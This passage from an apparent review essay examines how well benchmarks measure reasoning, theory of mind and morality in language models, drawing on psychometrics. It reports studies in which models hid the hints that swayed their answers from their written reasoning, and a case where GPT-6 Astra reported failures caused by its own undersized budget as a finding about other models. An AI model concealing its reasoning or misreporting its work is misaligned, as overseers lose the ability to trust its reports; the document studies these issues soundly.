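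Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger while keeping its rules the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models that wrote out long reasoning before answering did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help much.

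Within days Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the language model Claude Opus as his co-author. It pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models had failed, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution. It also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers had become too long to write out. When the models could answer with a short program that printed the moves, they did well on 15 disks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models could have remembered.

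The arithmetic of the puzzle supports part of the reply. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 36% chance of getting all of them right. At 99.99%, the chance is 90%. A complete failure on a large puzzle can therefore come from rare slips in carrying out a correct method, so it doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the method.

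*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the puzzles. When the river crossings were limited to solvable ones, the models handled more than a hundred pairs. But on the Tower of Hanoi they still went wrong at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time, so the length of the answer does not fully explain the failures. Together, these experiments are poor evidence that models cannot reason, but better evidence that the models of 2025 did not carry out long procedures reliably, which a score on short puzzles would not have shown.

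Checking a model's written reasoning for valid steps may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. In the cases where a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rest of the time, the models argued for the new answer without mentioning the hint that had apparently led them to it.

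Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar fault without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two studies are compatible, because a model may be consistent about simple comparisons and still leave a hint out of its written reasoning. Together they show that how far to trust written reasoning depends on the model and the kind of question. It is probably more trustworthy when the problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down, since the model then has to use some of the written steps to reach its answer.

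All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and scores have risen a great deal. Besides its result on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. This is strong evidence of reasoning under the first definition, success on new problems. It is weaker evidence that the model reasons in valid steps, because FrontierMath grades final answers. The team behind the ARC tests describes GPT-6 Astra's result as a step change in interactive reasoning, but does not accept a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

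### Proofs and office work

Some recent results let readers inspect every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, made with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Linford reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (2026) that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The published version is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and mathematicians report that the code compiles. A few days later Anthropic released a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the best-known open problem in computer science, and credited it to a Claude model (Linford, *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*).

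Several of the doubts about benchmarks do not apply to these proofs. Nobody had a proof for the models to memorise, so contamination cannot explain the result. Every step in the finished proof is valid, because Lean would have rejected it otherwise. But Lean checks only the finished proof, which a system could have found by trying thousands of bad ideas and discarding them, much as people do. A mathematician also contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is evidence of what he and Claude could do together. And two proofs in mathematics do not show the breadth that a good reasoner should have under the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

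The evidence on breadth is more mixed. In Hong's comparison, even the two top models on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. The leaders of an earlier round in October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met mainly the easier requirements. But the average also leaves out some work that models can already do, since Epoch had dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

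The index may still have predictive value. It is meant to compare models with one another, while Epoch's standard compares them with a competent employee, so even the best model can fall short of that standard. The October leaders had equal averages on Epoch's tasks and close scores on the index, so the two measures agreed for that pair.

Models with close totals can also have different strengths. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the October pair had overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The ranking in real work also seems to depend on the tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra,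 came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Results like these are evidence about usefulness, and only partly about reasoning. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart for Epoch, it crammed in too much information, which is more a failure of taste than of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra made a mistake closer to a failure of reasoning in a pilot experiment. It gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then it reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A good reasoner would have asked what else could have caused them. Freelance projects require an even wider mix of abilities. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model, Fable 5, produced work as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects. These included architecture, animation and audio, so a model could fail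 many of them because it draws badly.

Hong and colleagues found that models do better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, which may explain why systems that help to prove famous conjectures can misread a failed experiment. A proof is about as clearly defined as a task can be. Lean can check at once whether an attempt has worked, so a system can keep trying, but no program can check whether a research plan is sensible. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Fable 5.2 is often at the level of a human expert but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, and that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors. People's abilities are uneven too, but someone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would seldom need help to notice a faulty experiment, and the word "reasoning" leads readers to expect the same of a model.

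### What each account allows people to say

On the nomological account, researchers can say that the leading models do very well on many of the tasks psychologists use to measure reasoning. To claim that the models have reasoning ability in the sense of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, researchers would also have to show that the theory's relations hold among models and are not just an effect of compute. Results from two models on ten sets of tests cannot show this. Until someone collects such data, a benchmark maker who cites the theory is using its definition of reasoning without the corresponding evidence for models.

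Borsboom's account is stricter about causes. It does not support the claim that a single attribute called reasoning causes the scores, because nobody has identified one. But it is also more open, since it does not require models to resemble people. Something other than recall of an existing proof produced the new proofs, and researchers could look for it in the models even if it had no counterpart in people.

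Kane's account supports the most claims today, as long as each claim stays close to its evidence. One may conclude that current models, working with people, can produce valid proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A company may expect from a leading model's scores that it will do well on tasks where the company can check the answers automatically, but not that it could run the research department. If two models have equal scores, the company should try both on its own work before choosing.

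## Theory of mind: when the human measures themselves disagree

Psychologists could offer AI researchers a well-supported network for reasoning, but they have nothing comparable for theory of mind. They have dozens of theory-of-mind tests, but a person's score on one is often a poor predictor of their score on another. Anyone testing a language model for theory of mind has to decide which of these tests, if any, measures it.

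### The false-belief task

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, describe the best-known test of theory of mind, in which a researcher acts out a story for a child with two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the researcher asks the child, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

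The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. A child who answers "the box" has said where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. Researchers often also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child followed the story. Children usually master the task at around age four.

Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If she had seen Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without thinking about Sally.

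Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024) point out in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* that even this short story draws on several connected ideas. What Sally saw explains what she believes, her wish for the marble explains why she looks for it, and her belief and her wish together explain why the empty basket will surprise her. If people understand minds through one system of ideas like this, those who are good at one kind of question about minds should also be good at the others.

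### Several abilities under one name

Experts use "theory of mind" in two ways. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked 45 researchers to agree on a vocabulary. The first meaning is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, which the panel preferred to call "mentalizing". The second is the use of everyday knowledge about minds, such as that different people have different beliefs, to make those attributions. In this second sense, theory of mind is only one way of mentalizing. Eighty percent of the panel supported keeping "theory of mind" for the second meaning, but researchers who test language models usually mean the ability.

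The ability itself has several parts, and the tests for them look very different.

| Ability | Test | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Representing beliefs | Higher-order false belief | Judge whether one character thought that another was wrong about what a third wanted |
| Explaining and predicting behaviour | Strange Stories | Explain why a character said something untrue or ironic |
| Reading emotion | Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Look at a photograph of someone's eyes and choose a word such as "pensive" or "hostile" |
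| Using this knowledge with others | Director task | Move objects as instructed by someone who cannot see all of them |

A person might be good at predicting what others will do but bad at noticing how they feel, or the reverse. For example, a salesman might predict exactly what a customer will buy without noticing that she is upset.

### How well the human tests agree

Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. Scores on the different tests hardly correlated with one another at any age. Montgomery and colleagues report that the correlations among the adults ranged from −.115 to .125.

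Montgomery and colleagues tried again with 207 students and a set of tests chosen on theoretical grounds. One was the Animations task, in which people describe what two moving triangles seem to be doing to each other. Their tests had low reliability, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The second column of figures shows their results after this correction.

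| Pair of tests | Correlation | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories and higher-order false belief | .27 | .47 |
| Animations and higher-order false belief | .19 | .29 |
| Animations and Strange Stories | .18 | .32 |
| Eyes test and higher-order false belief | .11 | .24 |
| Eyes test and Strange Stories | .08 | .21 |
| Eyes test and Animations | .07 | .16 |

Even at the strongest corrected correlation, the two tests share only about 22% of their reliable variance. The link between reasoning and working memory is far stronger. The corrected figures for the eyes test are rough, because its reliability was only .31.

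Strange Stories and higher-order false belief correlated .27 with each other and nearly as much with vocabulary (.22 and .25, respectively). By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is poor evidence of discriminant validity. But the correlation between the two tests fell only to .26 when Montgomery and colleagues controlled for vocabulary and other background variables, so the tests share something besides language.

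The largest review gives a somewhat more favourable picture. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, found 273 studies that used 75 measures. Of 93 correlations between measures, 63 were above .19. However, two tests that correlate .19 share less than 4% of their variance, and where a study reported several correlations for the same pair, they counted the highest. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found that one pair, Strange Stories and the eyes test, correlated .089 on average across 27 samples.

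Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list many studies in which two tests "failed to correlate significantly". This is weaker evidence than the average correlation, because a true correlation of .19 will usually not reach significance in a study of 50 people. They argue against the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, so their article concentrates on failures.

### Why the correlations are low

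Some low correlations could arise even if all the tests measured one ability. About half of the measures in Yeung and colleagues' review were so easy for adults that average scores came close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate. Only 26 of the 75 measures were designed to detect differences between ordinary adults.

Children may also master the tests in a fixed order. In one group aged 7.5 to 11.5, 79% passed a test about hiding one's emotions, while 41% passed a test about sarcasm, a figure that Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues cite in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*. Suppose that every child who understood sarcasm also passed the easier test. The two results would correlate only

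(.41 − .79 × .41) / √(.79 × .21 × .41 × .59) = .43,

although the order was perfect. If 90% passed one test and 10% the other, the correlation would be .11.

Limited variation in scores and unreliable tests do not fully explain the low correlations. Warnell and Redcay found wide variation on all their tests at every age, so the scores could have correlated. Yeung and colleagues corrected for unreliability in the correlations between the eight most popular tests, but the number above .19 rose only from 18 to 21 out of 27. The remaining explanation is that the tests measure different things.

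Group differences could support the tests even if correlations do not. Early studies reported that autistic people scored about 1.7 standard deviations lower than others on Strange Stories. In more than a dozen replications that Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite, the average gap was about 0.2, and the true gap may be zero. Yeung and colleagues, by contrast, count 10 of 11 studies as evidence that Strange Stories separates groups as expected. But they include comparisons involving people with schizophrenia, children and older adults, and they count whether groups differed, not by how much.

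Even a large gap between groups would be hard to interpret. Children who are deaf or have a specific language impairment also fail false-belief tasks more often than other children, and in one study, understanding of spoken language predicted nearly half the variance in scores. This is a source of irrelevant easiness for a language model, since its excellent command of language will help it on a test that people fail partly because they struggle with language.

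### Two criteria for a test

Quesque and Rossetti (2020), in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, argue that most classic tests do not require test takers to represent another person's mental state. By their criteria, a theory-of-mind test must require people to attribute a mental state to someone and to keep it separate from their own.

The false-belief task meets both, because a child who confuses Sally's belief with her own knowledge gives the wrong answer. Strange Stories also meets both. The eyes test does not, in their view, because a person can learn to associate a certain look with the word "worried" without representing what anyone is worried about. They say the same of the Animations task, which people might complete by recognising patterns of movement.

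Under these criteria, Strange Stories and false belief should correlate with each other, while the eyes test and the Animations task should not correlate with either. Montgomery and colleagues' data fit this only partly. Strange Stories and false belief had the strongest correlation, and the eyes test was only weakly related to them, but the Animations task belonged to the same statistical factor as the first two. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that all three require people to make sense of a character's actions within a story.

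The criteria help researchers decide what a test could measure. They do not show that the test measures it, because a test could meet the criteria on paper and people could still find another way to the answer.

### Borrowing a weak network

Freiesleben's advice to start from the human network is harder to follow for theory of mind, because that network yields few predictions that a benchmark could fail. A researcher could cite the view that understanding minds is one ability if a new benchmark correlated with an eyes test, or cite Warnell and Redcay if it did not.

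Strong correlations would raise a different problem. Most benchmark scores rise together in language models, so tests of false belief, irony and emotion might correlate .70 among models, far more than among people. The correlations would then not match the human results, even though they would look like good convergent evidence.

Researchers could choose a narrower construct. The link between Strange Stories and higher-order false belief is some evidence for an ability to take a character's perspective in a story. A benchmark of such items could be named after that ability, and its makers could predict that scores would correlate more strongly with Strange Stories than with the eyes test, even among models of similar size. But a network of three or four relations still leaves the construct loosely defined, as Cronbach and Meehl warned.

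A new network built from data on models might not match what readers expect of someone with a good theory of mind, such as being tactful and easy to get on with. Even for people, there is little evidence that test scores predict these traits. For the eight most popular tests, Yeung and colleagues found only nine studies of links with social life, and four had positive results.

### GPT-4 and the six-year-olds

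The psychologist Michal Kosinski published the first widely discussed results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), he gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks. Each consisted of a story in which a character had a false belief, three similar stories in which the belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies.

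Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models as a by-product of training, or the classic tests did not measure it. The weak correlations between people's scores on different theory of mind tests make the second possibility more plausible. The comparison with six-year-olds also relies on a pattern found in humans, that children pass more of these tests as they grow older. GPT-4 did not develop as a child does, and it could do things six-year-olds cannot, such as draft a contract, so its score does not correspond to any age.

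*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reproduces one of the items. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate.

In 2023 Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard and one of Hu's co-authors, changed details of the task in ways that should reverse the answer. For example, he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn. Models that had passed the original task still predicted that she would believe the label.

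Failures like this suggest that the models had learned a pattern about misleading labels. But a model might also fail an altered item because it doesn't connect transparent plastic with being able to see what is inside, which is a gap in its knowledge of plastic rather than in theory of mind. People make mistakes on altered items too, although models made significantly more.

The wording can also mislead. Suppose the story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Nobody watching the scene would think about this, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

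### The faux pas test

In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA-2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, covering false beliefs, hints, irony, Strange Stories and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on the faux pas test, the only one on which LLaMA-2 beat people.

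A faux pas is a remark that hurts or embarrasses someone because the speaker doesn't know an important fact. For example, a visitor tells her host that the curtains are hideous, unaware that he has just bought them. The key question is whether the visitor knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not give enough information, which counted as wrong.

In a follow-up, Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known. GPT-4 then did very well. Its original score reflected a tendency to avoid committing to an answer, not an inability to make the inference. They also wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know. LLaMA-2 often still answered that the speaker did not know, so its high score probably came from a tendency to attribute ignorance.

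The original test therefore underestimated one model and overestimated the other. Its total score could not show this, because a model that always answers "she didn't know" gets full marks when every item contains a faux pas. Correcting the test required adding items for which the opposite answer is correct.

Different tests also gave very different results for GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for theory of mind. They may have tested another version of GPT-4 and set a higher standard, but the contrast with Kosinski's and Strachan's results shows how much a model's score depends on the choice of test.

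### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean that a model attributes the same mental states as people do when given the same observed actions, or that it uses the same computation as people to get from the actions to the mental states.

Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication. A program could give the same right answers as people by looking them up in a stored table, without calculating anything. Each time it failed, an engineer could add the missing product, which would improve its score without changing its method. Something similar could happen if a company trained its model on the altered stories after researchers published them. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing models that nobody can update between tests.

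A theory-like computation would use ideas about how beliefs lead to actions to infer beliefs from actions. Suppose Sally goes to the basket 95% of the time if she believes the marble is there, and 5% of the time if she believes it is in the box. If both beliefs seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing her walk to the basket makes the first belief 19 times as likely as the second. The same knowledge would let someone predict where she will look, explain why she went there and choose what to tell her.

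Most of the positive results concern whether a model's answers match people's, while researchers designed most of the altered items to test whether its method resembles people's, so both sets of results can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about the method because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. But psychologists disagree about what method people use. Some think people reason from a theory, others that they imagine themselves in the other person's place, and others that they perceive some mental states directly. Until this is settled, a researcher can show that a model's method is unreliable, but not that it is the human one.

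### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model might predict what others will do and then fail to act on that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind. They argue that most benchmarks measure only literal theory of mind. With people, testers can usually assume that someone who has one ability also has the other.

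They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not playing the best response to its partner. Over T rounds, the regret per round is

(1/T) × Σ (rₜ* − rₜ),

where rₜ* is the reward for the best response in round t and rₜ is the reward the player received.

The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, always playing paper earns 1 point per round, while mixing the three moves evenly earns 0 on average, a regret of 1 per round.

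| | Correct predictions of the opponent's move | Regret if the player had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | .048 | .971 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | .119 | .857 |
| Mixtral | 96.7% | .050 | .542 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | .039 | .083 |

In rock-paper-scissors, LLaMA-2 predicted its opponent's next move almost perfectly but still played little better than at random. Playing each move equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but a poor one against an opponent that has played rock fifty times in a row.

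The simple program in the last row, which counted the opponent's past moves and tried out replies, did best on all three measures even though it has no concept of belief. This game does not test theory of mind by Quesque and Rossetti's first criterion, since nobody has to attribute a mental state to an opponent that always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the capability by the problem it solves and do not require an explicit model of the other's mind. Their game provides good evidence that a model can fail to use what it predicts, but it is a poor test of whether the model understands beliefs.

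Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that comes closer to combining the two. In it, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track what characters in social situations believed, but struggled to use this to choose an action.

Later work has moved further from short written stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which role-playing models state their thoughts before each remark. The benchmark covers beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, including what one character thinks about another's thoughts. Even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark of functional theory of mind for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment.

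Models showed this weakness on false beliefs even though they had been passing written false-belief tasks for years. Their success on the stories may not carry over to conversation, or conversation may add other demands, such as remembering who said what. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking the model factual questions about the same conversation and checking whether it also does worse than people on those.

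### What the marble item supports

If a current model is given the Sally story and answers "the basket", that answer alone supports almost no conclusion on Kane's account. The model could have picked between the two containers by chance, or reproduced the answer from training data, since the story is in so many textbooks. To conclude that the model infers what Sally believes, a researcher needs stories on which a shortcut would fail. The table shows how four shortcuts would perform.

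| Story | Correct answer | Always say "basket" | Name the container mentioned first | Name the container without the marble | Name the old place if Sally left, otherwise the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves the marble from basket to box while Sally is out | Basket | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Anne moves it from box to basket while Sally is out | Box | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
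| Sally stays and watches Anne move it from basket to box | Box | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Sally is out, but Anne phones to say she has moved it from basket to box | Box | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Three of the shortcuts would get full marks on a test made only of stories like the first two. The phone call is the only item that the last shortcut gets wrong. Kosinski's true-belief stories served the same purpose, so his results are stronger evidence than results from false-belief stories alone would have been.

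The objects need to vary too. Hu and colleagues give the example of a fork that starts in the kitchen and ends up in the bedroom. A model might say that the fork's owner will look in the kitchen simply because people keep forks there. Reversing the two rooms would expose this.

If the researcher makes the box transparent, they should also ask the model whether Sally can see what is in it. A model that answers "no" has misunderstood the box, so its answer about her belief reveals little about its theory of mind. People should answer the same items, since otherwise nobody knows what score to expect from someone who understands beliefs.

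If a model answered correctly on many new stories of all these kinds, that would support the conclusion that it can work out from a short text where a character will look. This ability could be enough for a program that checks novels for inconsistencies, but a claim about helping people needs another test. Suppose Sally comes back and asks a robot controlled by the model to pass her the basket. A good helper would realise that she wants the marble and tell her that it is in the box, but a model that correctly predicts where Sally will look could still hand her the empty basket.

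### The same item on the other two accounts

On the nomological account, the marble item gets its meaning from how it relates to other variables. Among people, success should rise during early childhood, and scores on higher-order versions should correlate modestly with scores on Strange Stories. Models have no counterpart to age, and a correlation with Strange Stories might only reflect model size. A researcher could compare models of similar size and training, and predict that those with better scores on the marble items would also explain white lies better, but would not necessarily be better at naming emotions. If the prediction held, it would support the narrow construct of perspective-taking in stories, but not theory of mind in general, because the human evidence gives no reason to expect the other abilities to accompany it.

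Borsboom's account requires that a representation of Sally's belief inside the model causes its answer. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Mohsen Jamali and colleagues, who found that the numbers inside language models carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false. The models might not use this information to produce their answers, so the study is only suggestive.

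Nikhil Prakash and colleagues went further in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They gave Llama 3 models stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, with or without seeing what the other does. The models linked each character to an object and its state with internal tags. When asked what a character believed, the models used these tags to look back and retrieve the matching state. If one character could see the other, a further tag let the models take into account what the first had seen. When the researchers changed these internal signals, the answers changed as their explanation predicted.

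Borsboom's second condition requires this kind of evidence, which shows that the model didn't merely recite an answer to these stories. However, tags that link characters with objects might be a general way to keep track of facts, not something specific to beliefs. Psychologists control for this by replacing Sally with a camera that photographs the marble in the basket before Anne moves it, then asking where the marble is in the photograph. This problem has almost the same structure but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

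If disabling the mechanism ruined the model's answers about Sally but not those about the photograph, there would be a good case that the mechanism deals with beliefs in particular. If disabling it ruined both, the model might handle beliefs as one more kind of outdated record. That second result would show that the marble item measures something broader than its name suggests. It would not prove that the model lacks theory of mind, because people might partly handle beliefs the same way.

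Researchers would then need to check whether the same mechanism affects the model's answers about hints, faux pas and emotions, and its actions when it has to help Sally. People's scores correlate only weakly, which gives little reason to expect a single mechanism behind all of these tasks.

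## Morality: when the construct contains a standard of right and wrong

Psychologists disagree about what the Sally story measures, but they all accept that the correct answer is the basket. A test of morality may have no agreed answer, because people can understand a dilemma equally well and still disagree about what to do. Test makers also have different aims. They may want to know whether a model gives the same verdicts as people, whether it responds to morally relevant reasons, whether its values are stable, or whether it acts well.

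### One dilemma and four scoring keys

Suppose an AI assistant manages Maria's calendar, and her husband Tom asks it where she will be on Saturday. She will be arranging his surprise party, and she has told the assistant to keep it secret. Would it be all right for the assistant to say that she will be at work?

| Target | What the tester does | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's verdicts | Asks 100 people, 80 of whom accept the lie | Accepting the lie |
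| Sensitivity to relevant reasons | Replaces the party with an affair, then Saturday with Sunday | A different verdict for the affair, the same verdict for Sunday |
| Stable values | Rewords the question and asks about similar lies | Answers that agree with one another and with the values the model states |
| Acting well | Lets the assistant reply to Tom | A reply that treats both Tom and Maria as it should |

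A model that condemns every lie would score zero on agreement. It would also fail on reasons, because it gives the same verdict on the party and the affair. But its values would be perfectly stable, and it might act well by telling Tom that it doesn't discuss Maria's plans, which would keep the secret without lying.

To score agreement, a tester can build the answer key by counting people's answers, but must choose whom to ask. To score stable values, the tester needs to check only consistency, so a consistently cruel model could get full marks. To score sensitivity to reasons, however, the tester must decide which details matter morally, such as an affair but not the day of the week. To score conduct, the tester must decide what the assistant ought to do.

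These decisions are moral judgements, so a theory of the construct includes claims about how people ought to judge or act, as well as a description of how they do. Surveys can show that most people think a lie is worse when it hides an affair, but not that they are right.

### An argument from the study of well-being

Researchers who measure well-being face a similar difficulty, because saying that someone's life is going well is partly a value judgment. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) reconstruct the logic of construct validation as three conditions. A measure should start from a plausible theory of the construct, people's answers should track the construct, and the scores should fit what else researchers know. They think this logic is sound but that researchers neglect the theory and rely on statistics.

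One example is the five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores correlated .43 with interviewers' ratings of how active they remained and how far they pursued self-directed learning. Researchers counted this correlation as evidence of validity, but it is good evidence only if people who stay active in old age tend to be satisfied with their lives.

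Checking whether a measure's correlations look plausible rules out too few measures. Questionnaires that ask people to judge their lives correlate more strongly with material prosperity, while those that ask about feelings correlate more strongly with having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Both patterns look plausible. Some researchers prefer life judgements because they vary more with circumstances such as income. But if well-being consists of pleasure, it may not depend much on income, and the questionnaires about feelings would measure it more accurately.

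Neglecting theory can also leave a test with the wrong items. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, asks people whether they feel "alert", "attentive" and 18 other things, but not whether they feel joyful, sad, anxious or calm. Its makers began with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that made little difference to the results. Alexandrova and Haybron object that a word can add little statistically and still describe a feeling that matters more to people's lives than those the test kept. They propose a fourth condition, normative validity, which requires a measure to reflect what is important about its construct.

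A psychologist could reply that PANAS measures mood and was never meant to measure well-being as a whole. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, help this reply by distinguishing associative theories, which describe how things such as mood, health and income go together, from characterising theories, which state what well-being is. A researcher can report that cheerful people are healthier without a view on what makes a life good, but needs one to report that a policy increased well-being. Alexandrova and Haybron point out that researchers often use mood scores to make such claims about well-being.

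Lange and Grünbaum also raise a problem for using validation to settle normative questions. Alexandrova later argued that construct validation gives reason to trust well-being scales. They object that this argument succeeds only if evidence can revise theories of well-being. Many moral philosophers deny that it can, and a sceptic who agrees with them will not be reassured by any pattern of correlations.

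Much of Alexandrova and Haybron's argument carries over to morality, and the fault they find in PANAS could be worse there. Nearly everyone would agree that torturing a child for fun is wrong, so answers to an item about it would hardly vary, and factor analysis would give a test maker no reason to keep it. The remaining items would be good for comparing people's moral outlooks but poor for checking that a model is safe to leave with children.

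The proposed remedy is weaker for morality. Alexandrova and Haybron can assume that every theory of well-being gives some weight to how people feel about their lives. Moral theories sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same act, so a test that reflects what matters under one theory may contradict another. Alexandrova (2018) suggests a more modest procedure of making a measure's value assumptions explicit, checking whether they hold up across people's disagreements, and consulting those concerned. The assumption that the day of the week is irrelevant to Maria's case would pass easily, but the assumption that a kind lie is acceptable would not.

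### What the Defining Issues Test rewards

The Defining Issues Test, the best-known test of moral reasoning, bases its scoring on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral development progresses through three levels. People at the lowest level think about punishment and personal benefit, those at the middle level about social norms and good relations with others, and those at the highest, "postconventional" level about universal principles they can use to judge those norms.

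*Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* describes the second version of the test, which presents five dilemmas, each with 12 issues that people rate and rank by importance. For a dilemma about stealing medicine, the issues might include the risk of prison, the need to uphold the law, and whether a right to life outweighs a right to property. The test scores how much weight people give to each kind of consideration, not whether they would steal.

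An analysis of more than 44,000 people's answers found that the test's items fall into the three groups its scoring is based on. Education level accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in scores. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of tests of moral decision-making, reports that scores also relate to cognitive ability and political orientation as theory predicts, and calls the test a possible gold standard.

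The correlation with education fits Kohlberg's theory, but it would also arise if university taught people to recognise principled-sounding arguments. Language models are trained on many such arguments, which may be another source of irrelevant easiness. The correlation with politics is harder to interpret. Someone who believes that respect for law is the most important moral reason will score lower than someone who appeals to abstract rights. Whether the first person reasons less well or only has a different morality depends on whether Kohlberg ranked the levels correctly, which factor analysis cannot determine.

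*Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* describes a shorter version with three stories and eight questions about each. The score is the share of the 24 answers that belong to each level. Earlier research found that the items work the same way across sex, political affiliation and religion. That rules out one kind of bias, but such a test can still rank conservatives' and liberals' reasons by a disputed standard. *To kill or not to kill* adds that a developmental scale has limited use for comparing morally mature people, such as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties and rights.

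### Judging and doing

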